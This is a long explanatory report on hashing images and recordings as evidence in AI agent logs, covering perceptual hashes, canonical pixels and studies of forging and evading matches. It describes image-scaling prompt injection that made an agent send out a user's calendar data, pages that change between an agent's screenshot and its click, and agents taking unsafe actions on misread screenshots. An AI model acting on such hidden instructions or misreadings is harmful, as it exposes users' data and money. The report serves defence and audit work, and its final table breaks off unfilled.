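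Differences this small won't make a model misread 48 as 480. In both files where bits changed, an unusually strong watermark had left some bits very close to the threshold between 0 and 1. A model reading a clear receipt has a far larger margin for error.

Photographs have similar problems. The JPEG standard allows decoders to round differently, so two correct programs can produce slightly different values for some pixels. Phones often store a photograph sideways and record in the file how to rotate it, but some programs don't apply the rotation. In that case the employee sees an upright receipt on his phone while the model receives a sideways one.

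Perceptual hashes should tolerate small differences between pixels, but Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the hash computation can depend on the computer. They computed a range of perceptual hashes for 200 lossless PNG images on an x86 server and an ARM laptop. Most of the methods, including the widely used PDQ and pHash, gave identical values on both machines for every image, but two older methods did not.

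| Method | Images with different hashes on the two computers | Largest difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marr–Hildreth, based on edges | 89% | 64 of 576 bits |
| wHash, based on wavelets | 14% | 31 of 64 bits |
| PDQ, pHash and the ISCC image code | 0% | None |

Two random 64-bit strings differ in 32 places on average, so in the worst case the two wHash values for one file were about as far apart as the hashes of unrelated pictures. With Marr–Hildreth, the two hashes of the same image were too far apart to count as a match at the benchmark's own threshold for 23 of the 200 images. Both methods filter the image with floating-point arithmetic, in which computers round fractions, and the results differed between the two processor types. Kazempourradi and colleagues advise anyone who computes fingerprints on one type of machine and checks them on another to avoid these two methods or fix the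 exact implementation. They compared only two computers, so the remaining methods might still give different results on other machines.

If the firm logged wHash values on a server and the client checked his copy on a laptop, a mismatch would prove very little, because the values could differ even if the two files were identical.

### Hashing canonical pixels

Hashing the decoded pixels avoids the mismatches that stripped location data causes, but only if everyone who checks the hash starts from the same pixel values. The usual solution is to hash canonical pixels, which are the decoded image in one fully specified format.

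*PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) uses this method to mark AI-generated images. The image generator adds an invisible watermark and issues a receipt, a cryptographic proof that it embedded the watermark according to the rules. The receipt is tied to a SHA-256 hash of the image's canonical pixels so that it applies only to that image. Two files with the same canonical pixels count as the same image, whatever else the files contain.

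Ko and Kim considered a perceptual hash for this purpose and rejected it. Different images can share a perceptual hash, so a receipt issued for one picture might also match another. With SHA-256, changing a single pixel invalidates the receipt.

But harmless edits invalidate the signature too. The researchers signed the pixel hashes of 100 images, then tested the signatures after heavy JPEG compression and after cropping and resizing. None remained valid in either test. The invisible watermark, designed to tolerate such changes, was still detectable in 94 of the compressed images and 87 of the cropped ones. PP-Mark therefore offers two checks, a tolerant one for routine screening and an exact one for cases that need strong evidence.

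A much simpler design may be enough for an agent log. Ko and Kim say that an ordinary signature on the image hash is sufficient and preferable when people trust the signer and only want to know whether an image has changed. They also show that a signature proves only who vouched for an image. When an authorised signer signed 100 images that had no watermark, all 100 signatures were valid.

The specification also has to define "canonical" by fixing the order of the colour channels, the number of bits for each, the colour space, the rotation and the treatment of transparent areas. It should include the width and height in the hash, since the same sequence of pixel values can form a tall picture or a wide one. For JPEG photographs, it needs to name an exact decoder, or the client's program may round a few pixels differently and produce a mismatch. For video, the YUV frames matched on the two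 computers, so the specification could call for hashing those frames or for using a colour conversion that gives identical results on every machine.

A log should store the hash of the canonical pixels alongside the file hash. The pixel hash is needed only when the file hash doesn't match, to identify copies whose files differ but whose pixels are intact.

### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

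Shrinking an image normally only removes detail, but someone can prepare an image that shows one thing at full size and something different after a particular program shrinks it. This is possible because some common scaling methods ignore most of the original pixels. A person who checks the original file then sees a different picture from the one the model receives.

Qixue Xiao and colleagues published the first detailed study of this in 2019. They showed that it affected image-recognition services from Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as well as the default scaling functions in popular machine-learning software. In one example, an image that people saw as a flock of sheep became a picture of a wolf when the software scaled it. The following year, Erwin Quiring and colleagues examined why only some scaling functions were vulnerable. They recommended methods that give every original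 pixel some weight in the result, which several libraries already offered. For systems that can't change their scaling method, they proposed filtering the image first to remove the pixels that carry the hidden picture.

The problem returned with AI agents. In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits reported that it had hidden instructions in images so that the text appeared only after the system shrank the images. The affected products were Google's Gemini command-line tool, the Gemini website and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the agent service Genspark. In one demonstration, the command-line tool sent a user's calendar data to an address the researchers controlled without asking first, because it was configured to approve such actions automatically.

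Trail of Bits recommended that systems avoid shrinking images and instead limit the size of uploads. If a system must shrink them, it should show the user the exact image the model will receive. It should also ask for confirmation before any sensitive action, whatever instructions an image appears to contain.

These findings matter for evidence because the attack works without breaking a hash. A receipt prepared in this way could show 48 dollars to the client and 480 to the model. The SHA-256 hash in the log would be correct, the employee could produce the file he uploaded, and anyone who opened it would conclude that the model had misread a clear receipt. This has the same effect as forging a hash match, but the employee needs only one file.

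A hash of the shrunken picture would help expose it, if someone can recreate that picture. If the log names the scaling software, its version and the target size, an investigator can shrink the employee's file the same way, confirm that the result matches the second hash, and look at the picture. If the log holds only the hash of the original file, the investigator has to guess how the system shrank it.

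### Screens that change before the agent acts

An agent that operates a computer takes a screenshot, sends it to the model, waits for an answer and then clicks. The screen can change during the wait, so a hash of the screenshot may correctly record what the agent saw without reliably showing what it clicked on.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay for an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds over ten desktop tasks and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Xu then tested what a hostile program could do in that time. The program ran on the same desktop with an ordinary user's rights, as a malicious app or browser extension might, and could not alter the agent or its instructions.

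The defence takes a second screenshot just before the click, compares it with the first and cancels the click if they differ too much. It also looks for suspicious new windows. The whole check adds less than 0.1 seconds.

| What changed after the screenshot | Clicks diverted without the check | Changes the check caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A window covered the whole screen | 30 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
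| A banner or dialog box appeared | 0 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| A hidden window moved in front of the button | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| The web page changed invisibly | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 |

The check caught all 180 visible changes and raised no false alarms in 30 normal runs. It could not detect the invisible change, in which the page looked identical but the button sent the order somewhere else. An unrelated flicker in the browser caused the one apparent detection.

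In the invisible case, hashes of the two screenshots could be identical. They would prove that the agent saw a normal "Place Order" button both times, but they would not reveal the fraud. Only a record of the page's underlying code could do that, and Xu suggests fingerprinting that code as a further defence.

The second screenshot also shows only the moment when the software takes it, so a match with the first doesn't rule out changes in between. In a run with another model, Qwen3.6-plus, the agent took 35 seconds to act, and a window that had covered the screen was gone by the time of the check.

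Comparing SHA-256 hashes of the two screenshots instead of the pictures themselves would not work either. On an idle desktop, the clock and the blinking cursor change under 0.05% of the pixels each second, according to Xu's figures. Even that changes the hash completely, so the software would constantly cancel harmless clicks. The check works because it allows small differences between the pictures, and anyone who wants to repeat the comparison later will need both pictures.

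In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the same delay in web browsers, where pages change even without a hostile program. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement can load late and cover the place where the agent was about to click. A dishonest site can time such changes on purpose.

In tests on nine specially built pages and five real websites, all ten open-source agents failed in some cases. Three coped when buttons moved, because they select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. But all ten failed when the information on the page changed. In one test, the agent had instructions to buy a ticket if it cost no more than 600 dollars. The page showed 500 dollars when the agent looked and 700 when it bought. A log with a hash of the first version of the page would support the agent's claim that the price was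 acceptable, even though the buyer paid 100 dollars over the limit.

Jiang and colleagues also propose a check just before each action, but theirs monitors the page's code and layout instead of comparing screenshots. They added it to one of the ten agents, which had failed all 14 cases, and ran each case ten times. The check blocked every failure. Warning the agent in its instructions to beware of pages that change made no difference.

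About 0.13 seconds still pass between the check and the action, though a site would have trouble timing a change to fall within that interval because it can't predict when the model will finish thinking. The check may also stop an agent for harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, and the researchers don't report how often this would happen in everyday use. Because the check works inside the browser, it wouldn't detect another program's window in front of the page. Xu's check would detect the window but can't inspect the page's internals, so an agent that uses both the desktop and the web has reason to run both checks.

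Jiang and colleagues suggest closing the interval completely by having browsers let an agent submit an action together with a fingerprint of the part of the page it relied on. The browser would carry out the action only if that part still matched the fingerprint. A reader could then confirm from the log that the ticket cost 500 dollars at the moment of purchase, which is impossible with a screenshot hash. No such feature is in general use yet.

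For existing systems, the log should at least record the screenshot and the click with separate times. If it gives one time for both, nobody can tell how much time the screen had to change between them.

### What the model took the picture to say

Now suppose that none of this went wrong. The log holds a hash of the picture at the size the model received, someone has kept that picture, and it clearly shows 48 dollars. The model still reported 480. The hash proves that the right picture was delivered, but it doesn't show how the model read it.

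Models sometimes misread pictures, and agents act on the errors. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) examines cases in which a false claim about a screenshot or document becomes the reason for an action. The model only has to misread the amount on an invoice or the company a page belongs to, even if nobody has planted an instruction. In an audit of 500 test tasks, all the unsupported claims that mattered led to unsafe actions when the agent had no safeguards. With safety instructions in the prompt, about half still did.

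They propose using certificates from separate programs as evidence instead of the model's own account. Each program reads the text on the screen or inspects the page's code, then issues a certificate stating what it found, where, and with what confidence. A fixed rule allows the action only if the certificates support it. In the same audit, this prevented all the unsafe actions.

Such certificates would add information to the expenses log that a hash can't supply. If a text-recognition program had certified the total as 48 dollars, the software could have stopped the payment of 480, and the client could later point to the conflict. But Zhang and colleagues say that a certificate records what a particular program asserted and doesn't guarantee that it is true. The text-recognition program and the model might both read 480 on a crumpled receipt with a stray mark after the 48.

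The firm could also give the same picture to the same model again, if the provider still offers it. The model may answer differently from one run to the next, because most systems choose each word partly at random. An answer of 48 would show that the model can read the receipt, and an answer of 480 would make a misreading more likely. Neither would establish why the model reported 480 on the day of the payment. It might have misread the digits, copied the figure from another document in its prompt, or read the total correctly and made a mistake afterwards.

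## How perceptual hashes work, and why they cannot show that content is unaltered

If a messaging app has recompressed the client's copy of the receipt, neither the file hash nor the pixel hash will match the log. But if the firm also logged a perceptual hash, he can at least check whether his copy looks like the photograph the firm received.

McKeown (2025) traces the perceptual hashes used in forensic investigations back to content-based image retrieval, which means searching for pictures by their appearance instead of by file name or caption. A good search tool finds the right picture even when the copy is slightly damaged, so it is poorly suited to showing the client whether anyone has changed the picture.

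### From a picture to a short code

Most perceptual hashes follow the same steps, which *Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sets out for images. The software first normalises the picture, usually by shrinking it and converting it to grey, so that copies of different sizes start out alike. It then extracts features, which are numbers describing patterns in the picture, and reduces them to a short code. Finally, it measures the distance between two pictures' codes and checks it against the match threshold. This is the Hamming distance for codes made of bits, and usually the ordinary (Euclidean) distance for codes made of larger numbers.

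In a toy six-bit hash, the software shrinks a photograph of the receipt to two rows of three squares and measures the brightness of each square from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A square brighter than the average of all six gets a 1, and any other square gets a 0. The receipt's total is in the middle square of the bottom row.

| Version of the photograph | Top row | Bottom row | Average | Code | Distance from original |
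| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, showing 480 | 200, 60, 220 | 70, 190, 70 | 135.0 | 101010 | 0 |
| Recompressed by an app | 198, 63, 217 | 72, 188, 71 | 134.8 | 101010 | 0 |
| Last digit erased, showing 48 | 200, 60, 220 | 70, 195, 70 | 135.8 | 101010 | 0 |
| Left third cropped off | 60, 140, 220 | 190, 130, 70 | 135.0 | 011100 | 4 |

Recompression changes all six brightness values slightly, but none crosses the average, so the code stays the same. Erasing the last digit removes some ink, which brightens one square from 190 to 195 and also leaves the code unchanged. Cropping leaves the total intact but moves the rest of the picture into different squares, which changes four of the six bits. At a match threshold of 1, the fraudulent copy with the erased digit therefore matches the original, while the cropped copy does not.

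The threshold has to be above zero because recompression can move a square that is close to the average to the other side of it. Storing more than six bits wouldn't solve the problem either. If the log held the six brightness values themselves, the fraudulent copy would differ from the original by a total of 5 and the recompressed copy by 13, so the fraudulent copy would look more faithful.

### The designs in use

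pHash and PDQ replace the toy's squares with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine detail. JPEG compression uses the same transform and mostly discards fine detail, so a hash built from the broad patterns hardly changes when someone recompresses the file.

*PhishSnap* (Minhaz, Meem and Hossain, 2025), which presents a browser extension that compares screenshots of web pages, describes pHash step by step. The software shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels, computes the DCT and keeps the 8 by 8 block of coefficients for the broadest patterns. Each coefficient becomes one bit of a 64-bit code. In this version, the bit is 1 if the coefficient is above the mean of the block, but Kazempourradi and colleagues describe pHash as using the median. The name is also ambiguous because the open-source library pHash contains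 four image hashes, only one of which is based on the DCT. A log that records "pHash" without naming the exact program may therefore be impossible to check later.

PDQ produces a 256-bit hash. It starts from a filtered 64 by 64 image and keeps a 16 by 16 block of coefficients, and it also scores how suitable the picture is for hashing. Facebook released PDQ in 2019 and credited pHash as an inspiration in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). Platforms use PDQ to exchange hashes of harmful images without exchanging the images.

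Microsoft's PhotoDNA (2009) is probably the best-known system of this kind, but Microsoft has never published the full algorithm. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together a likely description from public information. The software shrinks the picture to 26 by 26 grey pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares, each 6 pixels wide. For each square, it separately adds up the rises and falls in brightness, horizontally and vertically. This gives four values per square, or 144 in all, each between 0 and 255. Steinebach knew of no official threshold for a match, so users must choose their own.

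NeuralHash, which Apple presented in 2021, uses features learned by a neural network. The network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a further step reduces the list to 96 bits. Apple trained the network to produce nearly the same numbers for edited copies of a picture.

Other systems skip the reduction to bits and store the network's list of numbers as a learned descriptor. To compare two descriptors, the software usually measures the angle between them, and the threshold becomes a minimum similarity instead of a maximum distance. SSCD, a network built to recognise copies, produces 512 numbers. It is trained to give similar descriptors to altered versions of the same photograph and dissimilar ones to different photographs. DINOv2 is a general-purpose vision network whose smallest version in the benchmark below produces 384 numbers. Its descriptors reflect what a picture shows, which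 helps it recognise a cropped or tilted copy but may also lead it to match two different photographs of the same object.

A fingerprint of a recording needs to capture how the sound or picture changes over time. Chromaprint, widely used to identify music, measures how strongly each of the twelve notes of the scale sounds and produces a 32-bit value about eight times a second. To compare two recordings, the software finds the time shift at which they agree best and counts the bits that still differ. For video, Facebook and researchers at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia developed TMK+PDQF, which computes PDQ's features for individual frames and combines them in a way that preserves information about their timing. The resulting fingerprint takes about 263 kilobytes, compared with 32 bytes for one PDQ hash.

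### What survives ordinary handling

In their benchmark of October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues measured how well these methods recognise altered copies. They changed each of 2,000 product photographs in 35 ordinary ways and searched for the originals among 98,985 pictures. They counted how often the right original came first in the results, and how often it also passed a threshold that allowed only one false match in ten million comparisons.

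| Method | Stored size | Original ranked first | Original ranked first and passed the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pHash, 64 bits | 8 bytes | 56% | 37% |
| PDQ | 32 bytes | 58% | 50% |
| PDQ, also trying mirrored and turned copies | 32 bytes | 62% | 55% |
| DINOv2, small version | 1,536 bytes | 88% | 61% |
| SSCD | 2,048 bytes | 93% | 71% |
| Winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest | 1,024 bytes | 92% | 76% |

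Nearly every method still matched pictures almost perfectly after compression, rescaling and changes in brightness or colour. The methods differed mostly on cropping and rotation. After a crop to the central 70% of each side, which keeps about half the picture's area, PDQ ranked the original first for none of the pictures, DINOv2 for 91% and SSCD for 98%. PDQ also scored 0% after a rotation of 15 degrees. Phone apps that scan receipts routinely trim and straighten them, so a copy made in good faith may well fail to match.

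PDQ's 50% is therefore an average of very good results for some changes and very bad ones for others. Testing more crops would have lowered it, and testing more compression would have raised it. The figure for pHash is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 38%.

Screenshots are a problem for agent logs. When the researchers placed pictures inside screenshots, none of the perceptual hashes found the originals, and the best learned descriptor found only 18% of them. Each method computes one fingerprint for the whole image, and the original is only part of the screenshot. If the expenses agent viewed the receipt in a browser window and the log holds a perceptual hash of the whole screen, the employee's photograph probably won't match that hash.

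The benchmark left out PhotoDNA and NeuralHash for licensing reasons, but Steinebach tested PhotoDNA on 2,000 similar-looking photographs of cheerleaders, shrunk to 400 pixels on the longer side. At a threshold of 150, 98.7% of heavily compressed copies matched their originals. When he removed one row and one column of pixels, 98.65% still matched. When he removed nine of each, only 16% matched, and when he removed nineteen of each, none did. Raising the threshold to 300 matched 38% of the copies missing nineteen rows and columns, but at that threshold 0.6% of the photographs also matched a different photograph.

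For sound and video, Kazempourradi and colleagues had fewer unrelated recordings, so they used a looser threshold, meant to let 1% of unrelated queries match. Chromaprint detected 70% of the altered sound recordings. It found the original for every ten-second excerpt, but for only about 1% of recordings raised in pitch by two semitones. TMK+PDQF detected 63% of the altered video clips. It ranked the original first for 99% of simulated screen recordings, but for under 2% of clips cropped to half their width and height. The video results are less certain because the threshold actually let 6.6% of unrelated queries match.

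All these tests measure what Steinebach calls robustness, the ability to cope with normal processing. Security against someone who deliberately targets the hash is a separate property, and he points out that designers of such methods often didn't aim for it.

### Why a match does not rule out an alteration

Call the photograph that the firm received *x*, the copy that the client produces *y*, and the hash function *H*. The comparison establishes only whether

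distance(*H*(*x*), *H*(*y*)) ≤ *T*,

where *T* is the match threshold. The designers want this to hold for a recompressed copy. If it also holds for a copy with a different total, both copies produce the same verdict. When the two copies have identical codes, as in the toy example, no other rule for comparing the codes can separate them either. A function that ignores small changes can't be used to report them.

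Rough arithmetic suggests that a changed digit is small enough for the hash to miss. In a photograph of 3,024 by 4,032 pixels, a printed zero 40 pixels high might consist of 300 dark pixels. Each pixel of pHash's 32 by 32 image averages about 12,000 pixels of the photograph, so erasing the zero to turn 480 dollars into 48 brightens one pixel of the small image by about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. The DCT spreads that change over all its coefficients. With the usual scaling, none of them changes by more than about 0.3, whereas the broad patterns in a photograph typically have coefficients in the tens or hundreds. A bit flips only if its coefficient was already almost exactly at the dividing line, so the two receipts most likely have the same 64-bit hash.

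PDQ's larger grid doesn't change the conclusion much. A few more bits might flip, but users commonly count two PDQ hashes as a match if they differ in up to 31 of their 256 bits.

PhotoDNA can give an altered picture the same hash as the original. When Steinebach hashed simple test drawings, a drawing and a lighter version of it had identical hashes in two cases. He suggests that the software may increase the contrast before hashing, or that both versions had reached the maximum value of 255. In a collection of 160,000 photographs, he also found a colour picture and a black-and-white version of it at a distance of 50, well below the threshold of 150 to 175 that he considers a good compromise. Ignoring colour is sensible when looking for copies, but an agent that monitors a control panel may need to know whether a light is red or green. If the two colours are about equally bright, a hash that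 begins by converting the picture to grey may be the same for both.

Some changes matter to an AI model even though a person would barely notice them. In 2014, researchers slightly altered a photograph of a panda, and a neural network then classified it as a gibbon. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured a similar effect for fingerprints. They made small changes to 100 product photographs to mislead three neural networks, including DINOv2 and SSCD. Those two networks no longer matched the altered photographs to their originals, but PDQ still matched every one. They also altered 60 music tracks to mislead a neural network for sound. That network no longer recognised any of the tracks, but Chromaprint recognised them all.

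None of these tests had a model answer a question, so they don't show how often such a change would make a model misread a receipt. But the third network was a version of CLIP, and many AI models process pictures with a CLIP-family network. A PDQ match therefore can't rule out that the model received a picture that looked the same to people as the original but produced quite different numbers inside the network.

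Resemblance also doesn't show where a picture came from. Minhaz and colleagues compare a screenshot of a login page with stored hashes of genuine login pages, and the rule printed in their paper labels the page safe if it is close enough to one of them. But a good phishing page closely copies the page it imitates, so the most convincing fakes are the most likely to pass. Likewise, if an agent's log held a perceptual hash of the page where the agent entered a password, a match with the bank's real login page wouldn't show that the password went to the bank.

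### Could a stricter hash detect tampering?

One possible response is to adjust the threshold. *Evaluation of Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* tested seven perceptual hashes as detectors of manipulated images on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. These platforms compress and resize uploads, so the researchers looked for the threshold at which each hash best distinguished this processing from manipulation.

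This can work when someone replaces a face or a large object, because that may change the code more than the platform's processing does. But a threshold sorts changes by how much they alter the code, which can differ from how much they matter. In the toy example, no threshold both accepts the recompressed receipt and rejects the altered one.

An invisible change can sometimes move the code further than a visible edit would. Kazempourradi and colleagues embedded invisible watermarks in product photographs and compared the fingerprints before and after. For 62% of the photographs, the image codes of the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard for identifying digital content, no longer matched, compared with 0.3% for PDQ. The researchers attribute this to a step in which the ISCC software trims plain borders. On a white background, even a faint watermark can change how much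 it trims. Matches and failed matches are therefore both poor evidence of whether anyone tampered with an image.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* suggests another possible defence against manipulation, which is to hash finer blocks of the image. This makes the code longer and requires more computation and storage. Finer blocks should make the code more sensitive to a changed digit, but they also make it more sensitive to harmless changes. A hash so fine that every pixel counts would have much the same drawback as SHA-256.

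In the benchmark, Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this idea by dividing each picture into an 8 by 8 grid and computing a separate PDQ hash for every tile, hoping that differences between tiles would reveal where someone had edited the picture. They set the threshold so that the method would mark only 1% of the pixels in unedited copies as edited. The PDQ tiles scored 0.04 on F1, a measure that is 1 when the method marks exactly the edited pixels and 0 when it marks none of them.

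The method failed because JPEG compression alone changed the tiles' hashes. To avoid marking compressed but unedited areas, the threshold had to be so high that the software missed nearly all the real edits. Many tiles in a product photograph contain only blank background, and small rounding differences probably decide most of the bits in their hashes. Receipts are also mostly blank, so they might cause the same problem. The tiles did contain some information, since choosing a threshold afterwards for each comparison raised the score to 0.50, but that requires already knowing where the edit is.

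### How often edited pictures still match

Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested the argument by editing part of a picture and checking whether its fingerprint still led to the original. They made 6,000 edited pictures from 500 originals. The edits inserted a piece of another photograph, copied one area over another, changed the colours, removed something and filled the gap, or covered part of the picture with a label bearing new text. The edited area was 1, 3, 10 or 25% of the picture. They then compressed, shrank or cropped some of the edited pictures and left the rest without further changes.

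| Method | Edited pictures whose original came first |
| --- | --- |
| SSCD | 97.9% |
| DINOv2, small version | 93.4% |
| PDQ | 74.6% |
| ISCC image code | 50.2% |

Searching with an edited picture thus usually found the unedited original, except with the ISCC code. PDQ found the original less often than the learned descriptors did, but that doesn't make it a good detector of edits. The researchers had also cropped a quarter of the edited pictures, and cropping is one of the changes PDQ handles worst, so the edits themselves may account for few of its failures.

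The size of the edit made a large difference when the researchers required a match to pass a threshold, rather than just come first in a search. The threshold was meant to let only 1% of unrelated queries through. SSCD still matched 99% of the pictures in which 1% of the area had changed, but only 33% of those in which a quarter had changed. A fingerprint may therefore fail to match after a large edit, which an auditor might notice anyway, but it will nearly always match after a small one.

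The extra digit on the receipt occupies a rectangle of about 1,000 pixels in a photograph of 12 million, or 0.008% of the area. The smallest edits in the benchmark were more than 100 times as large, and SSCD accepted almost all of them. The researchers conclude that a fingerprint tolerant enough to find the original is "by design, not a tamper detector".

### Finding the edit with a stored original

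Someone who still has the original can do much better, because the fingerprint only has to find it, and comparing the pixels can then show what changed. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this on half of their edited pictures. Their software first aligned each picture with its original by matching small details, such as corners and patches of texture. One alignment method succeeded for 95.6% of the pictures, and a newer one based on neural networks succeeded for 99.0%. The software then compared the aligned pictures and marked the areas that differed.

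The simplest comparison worked best. The software aligned the two pictures with the older method, blurred both slightly, and measured the difference between their pixels. With false alarms limited to 1%, the same limit at which the PDQ tiles failed, this comparison scored 0.75. Methods that compared the pictures with neural networks scored between 0.53 and 0.64.

The score was 0.93 for replaced text and 0.84 for changed colours, but only 0.56 when a neural network had filled in the edited area. A well-filled gap in a plain background may differ from the original by only a few pixels. The high score for text is encouraging for receipts, but the labels in the test covered at least 1% of the picture, and the blurring could hide a single altered digit. An auditor who has both pictures would do better to settle a dispute over one total by reading the total in each.

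These scores assume that the software already has the right original. In a large archive, it has to find the original first, so the choice of fingerprint matters again. When the researchers counted every failed search as a failure to locate the edit, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.73 with SSCD, 0.69 with DINOv2, 0.53 with PDQ and 0.35 with the ISCC code. Requiring the fingerprint to pass a threshold would lower these scores further. An operator who keeps the originals can avoid the search by storing each one under its log entry number.

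The fingerprint of a sound recording keeps some information about when sounds occur. Chromaprint found the position of excerpts and re-recordings within the original to the nearest half-second in 98.9% of cases, with a typical error of 27 milliseconds. But locating a clip doesn't show that every word in it is genuine. If someone replaced one second of a 30-second phone call, perhaps to change "forty-eight" to "four hundred and eighty", only a few percent of the fingerprint's bits would differ, and the recording as a whole would probably still match. An auditor who had the full sequence of values could look for a cluster of differences at that moment. This is impossible with the ISCC audio code, which condenses the sequence into 64 or 256 bits and no longer records when each sound occurred.

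## Deliberate evasion and forged matches

In most of the tests so far, people compressed, cropped or retouched a picture without trying to influence its fingerprint, then checked whether the picture still matched. Someone with a reason to deceive can choose each change for its effect on the fingerprint.

A long hash doesn't prevent forged matches, because a perceptual hash changes gradually as the picture changes. An attacker can therefore alter a picture step by step to bring its hash closer to the target. If PDQ's 256-bit hashes were as unpredictable as SHA-256 hashes, the attacker would have to guess, and forgery would be impractical: an unrelated picture would have about one chance in 2^123 of coming within 31 bits of a given hash, the usual match threshold. Evasion is easier than forgery because any hash outside the threshold will do.

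### What an attacker needs to know

Studies of these attacks distinguish white-box attackers, who know the inside of the hash function, from black-box attackers, who can only observe its outputs or who know similar functions. Outsiders can run most of the well-known hashes, which limits how many systems secrecy can protect. Facebook published PDQ's code. Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA under a non-disclosure agreement, but a program presumed to be PhotoDNA leaked several years ago. Zhang and colleagues tested the leaked program in *Atkscopes*, along with a copy of NeuralHash that they extracted from Apple's software.

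White-box knowledge helps most against learned descriptors. Developers train a neural network by calculating how small changes to its weights affect its output, and an attacker who has the network can similarly calculate how small changes to each pixel affect the output. PDQ and PhotoDNA contain steps that block this calculation, so attackers need approximations or many trials.

How much the employee knows therefore depends on the firm's choice of fingerprint. If the expenses agent logs PDQ hashes, he can run PDQ on his own laptop as often as he likes without the firm noticing. If the firm uses a secret function and shows him no fingerprints, he learns only whether the firm rejects a receipt as a duplicate.

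### Attacks from 2020 to 2023

In 2020, two researchers showed that a white-box attacker could make tiny changes to a picture so that its hash exactly matched that of an unrelated picture. They succeeded with nearly every pair of pictures and every hash they tried, learned or hand-designed. They warned that someone could use such pictures to corrupt the index of a duplicate-detection service.

The following year Apple presented NeuralHash as part of a plan for client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device against a list of fingerprints before the device encrypts or uploads it. Anonymous researchers soon produced forged matches. A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt then found that slight changes to a picture could prevent or force a NeuralHash match. The group concluded that learned hashes were generally not ready for client-side scanning, and Apple later dropped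 its plan.

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) tested black-box evasion against PDQ, two versions of pHash, and two simpler hashes, aHash and dHash. More than 99.9% of the images went undetected after the attack and still showed the same content. Jain and colleagues assumed that the attacker could compute unlimited hashes, which they considered realistic when the hash function runs on the user's own phone. Their attack also altered the same picture in many different ways, so adding a few altered copies to the fingerprint list couldn't stop it. A looser matching threshold would catch more altered copies but also flag more innocent pictures.

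Evasion also works on services that the attacker can't inspect. Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, tried black-box attacks on live image search engines. The attacks were highly successful on TinEye and Bing and moderately successful on Google and Yandex. An investigator who uses such an engine to trace a suspicious receipt may therefore miss the original, even if it is online.

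Most of this work concerned evasion or learned hashes. In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) forged matches for PhotoDNA and PDQ, the two hashes that large platforms used most, by changing a picture so that it matched a chosen fingerprint. They found PDQ somewhat harder to attack. Later papers agree on a success rate of 100% for PDQ but differ on PhotoDNA, giving either 83% or 90%.

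The attacker in this study needs only the target's fingerprint, not the picture itself. Anyone who can read an agent's log entry therefore has a target for a forgery. A firm that publishes its log entries so that outsiders can check them also gives the fingerprints to forgers. Publishing only a digest of many entries, as the Agent Flight Recorder does, avoids this.

Prokos and colleagues also describe attacks in which someone alters an illegal picture so that its hash matches that of a harmless picture, then gets the altered version added to the list of known illegal images. The system then flags people who send the harmless picture. Firms that share a list of known fake receipts would face the same risk. A malicious contributor could submit a fake whose fingerprint matches someone's genuine receipt, and expenses agents would then reject the genuine one.

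### Tests of four widely used hashes

In 2025 Zhang and colleagues reported attacks on pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. The attacks were white-box for NeuralHash and black-box for the other three. Evasion succeeded against every hash for all 50 photographs. To forge matches, they altered one photograph in each of 50 unrelated pairs to match the other. This worked for every pair with pHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA, and for 92% or 98% of pairs with NeuralHash, depending on how they measured visible distortion.

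These rates depend heavily on what counts as a match. Zhang and colleagues compared 157 unrelated photographs with one another and set each threshold at the smallest distance they found. For PDQ this was 92 of the 256 bits, about three times the usual threshold of 31. A higher threshold makes evasion harder, so their evasion results would also hold at 31 bits. But it also makes forgery easier. The forged PDQ images were about 91 bits from their targets on average, and none would have counted as a match at 31 bits.

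Prokos and colleagues' software stopped as soon as a picture crossed the threshold, so their results don't show how much closer the match could have been. They show one forged PDQ pair at a distance of 38 bits, just outside the usual threshold. They point out that a closer match may reduce image quality.

Distortion in the 2025 tests varied by hash. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look to people, and is 0 for identical pictures. Pictures that evaded NeuralHash scored 0.19 on average, while those that evaded PDQ scored between 0.45 and 0.49, the largest change among the four hashes. Zhang and colleagues say the altered pictures kept their visual content, but acknowledge a trade-off between image quality and the attack's success. A slower version of their PDQ forgery reduced the distortion by about a third but took roughly ten times as long.

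Forging a match no longer requires expensive equipment. On ordinary desktop processors, it took about four minutes for PDQ and half an hour for PhotoDNA, where Prokos and colleagues had needed four hours on a graphics card. The faster attack distorted the image more than twice as much, though, so some of the speedup may have come from accepting a worse-looking image.

### Evasion and forgery with small changes

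In their October 2026 benchmark, Kazempourradi and colleagues limited how much the attacker could change each pixel, which shows more clearly what an attacker can achieve without visible damage. They describe a change of at most 2 levels on the 0 to 255 scale as imperceptible.

They also defined a forged match more strictly. The altered picture had to come first in a search of almost 99,000 pictures and pass a threshold that allowed about one false match in a million comparisons. Zhang and colleagues had based their thresholds on 12,246 comparisons, too few to tell a rate of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand.

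The table gives results for attackers who knew the method, with 100 product photographs in each test.

| Method | Evasion, with changes of at most 2 levels | Forged matches, with the largest change allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
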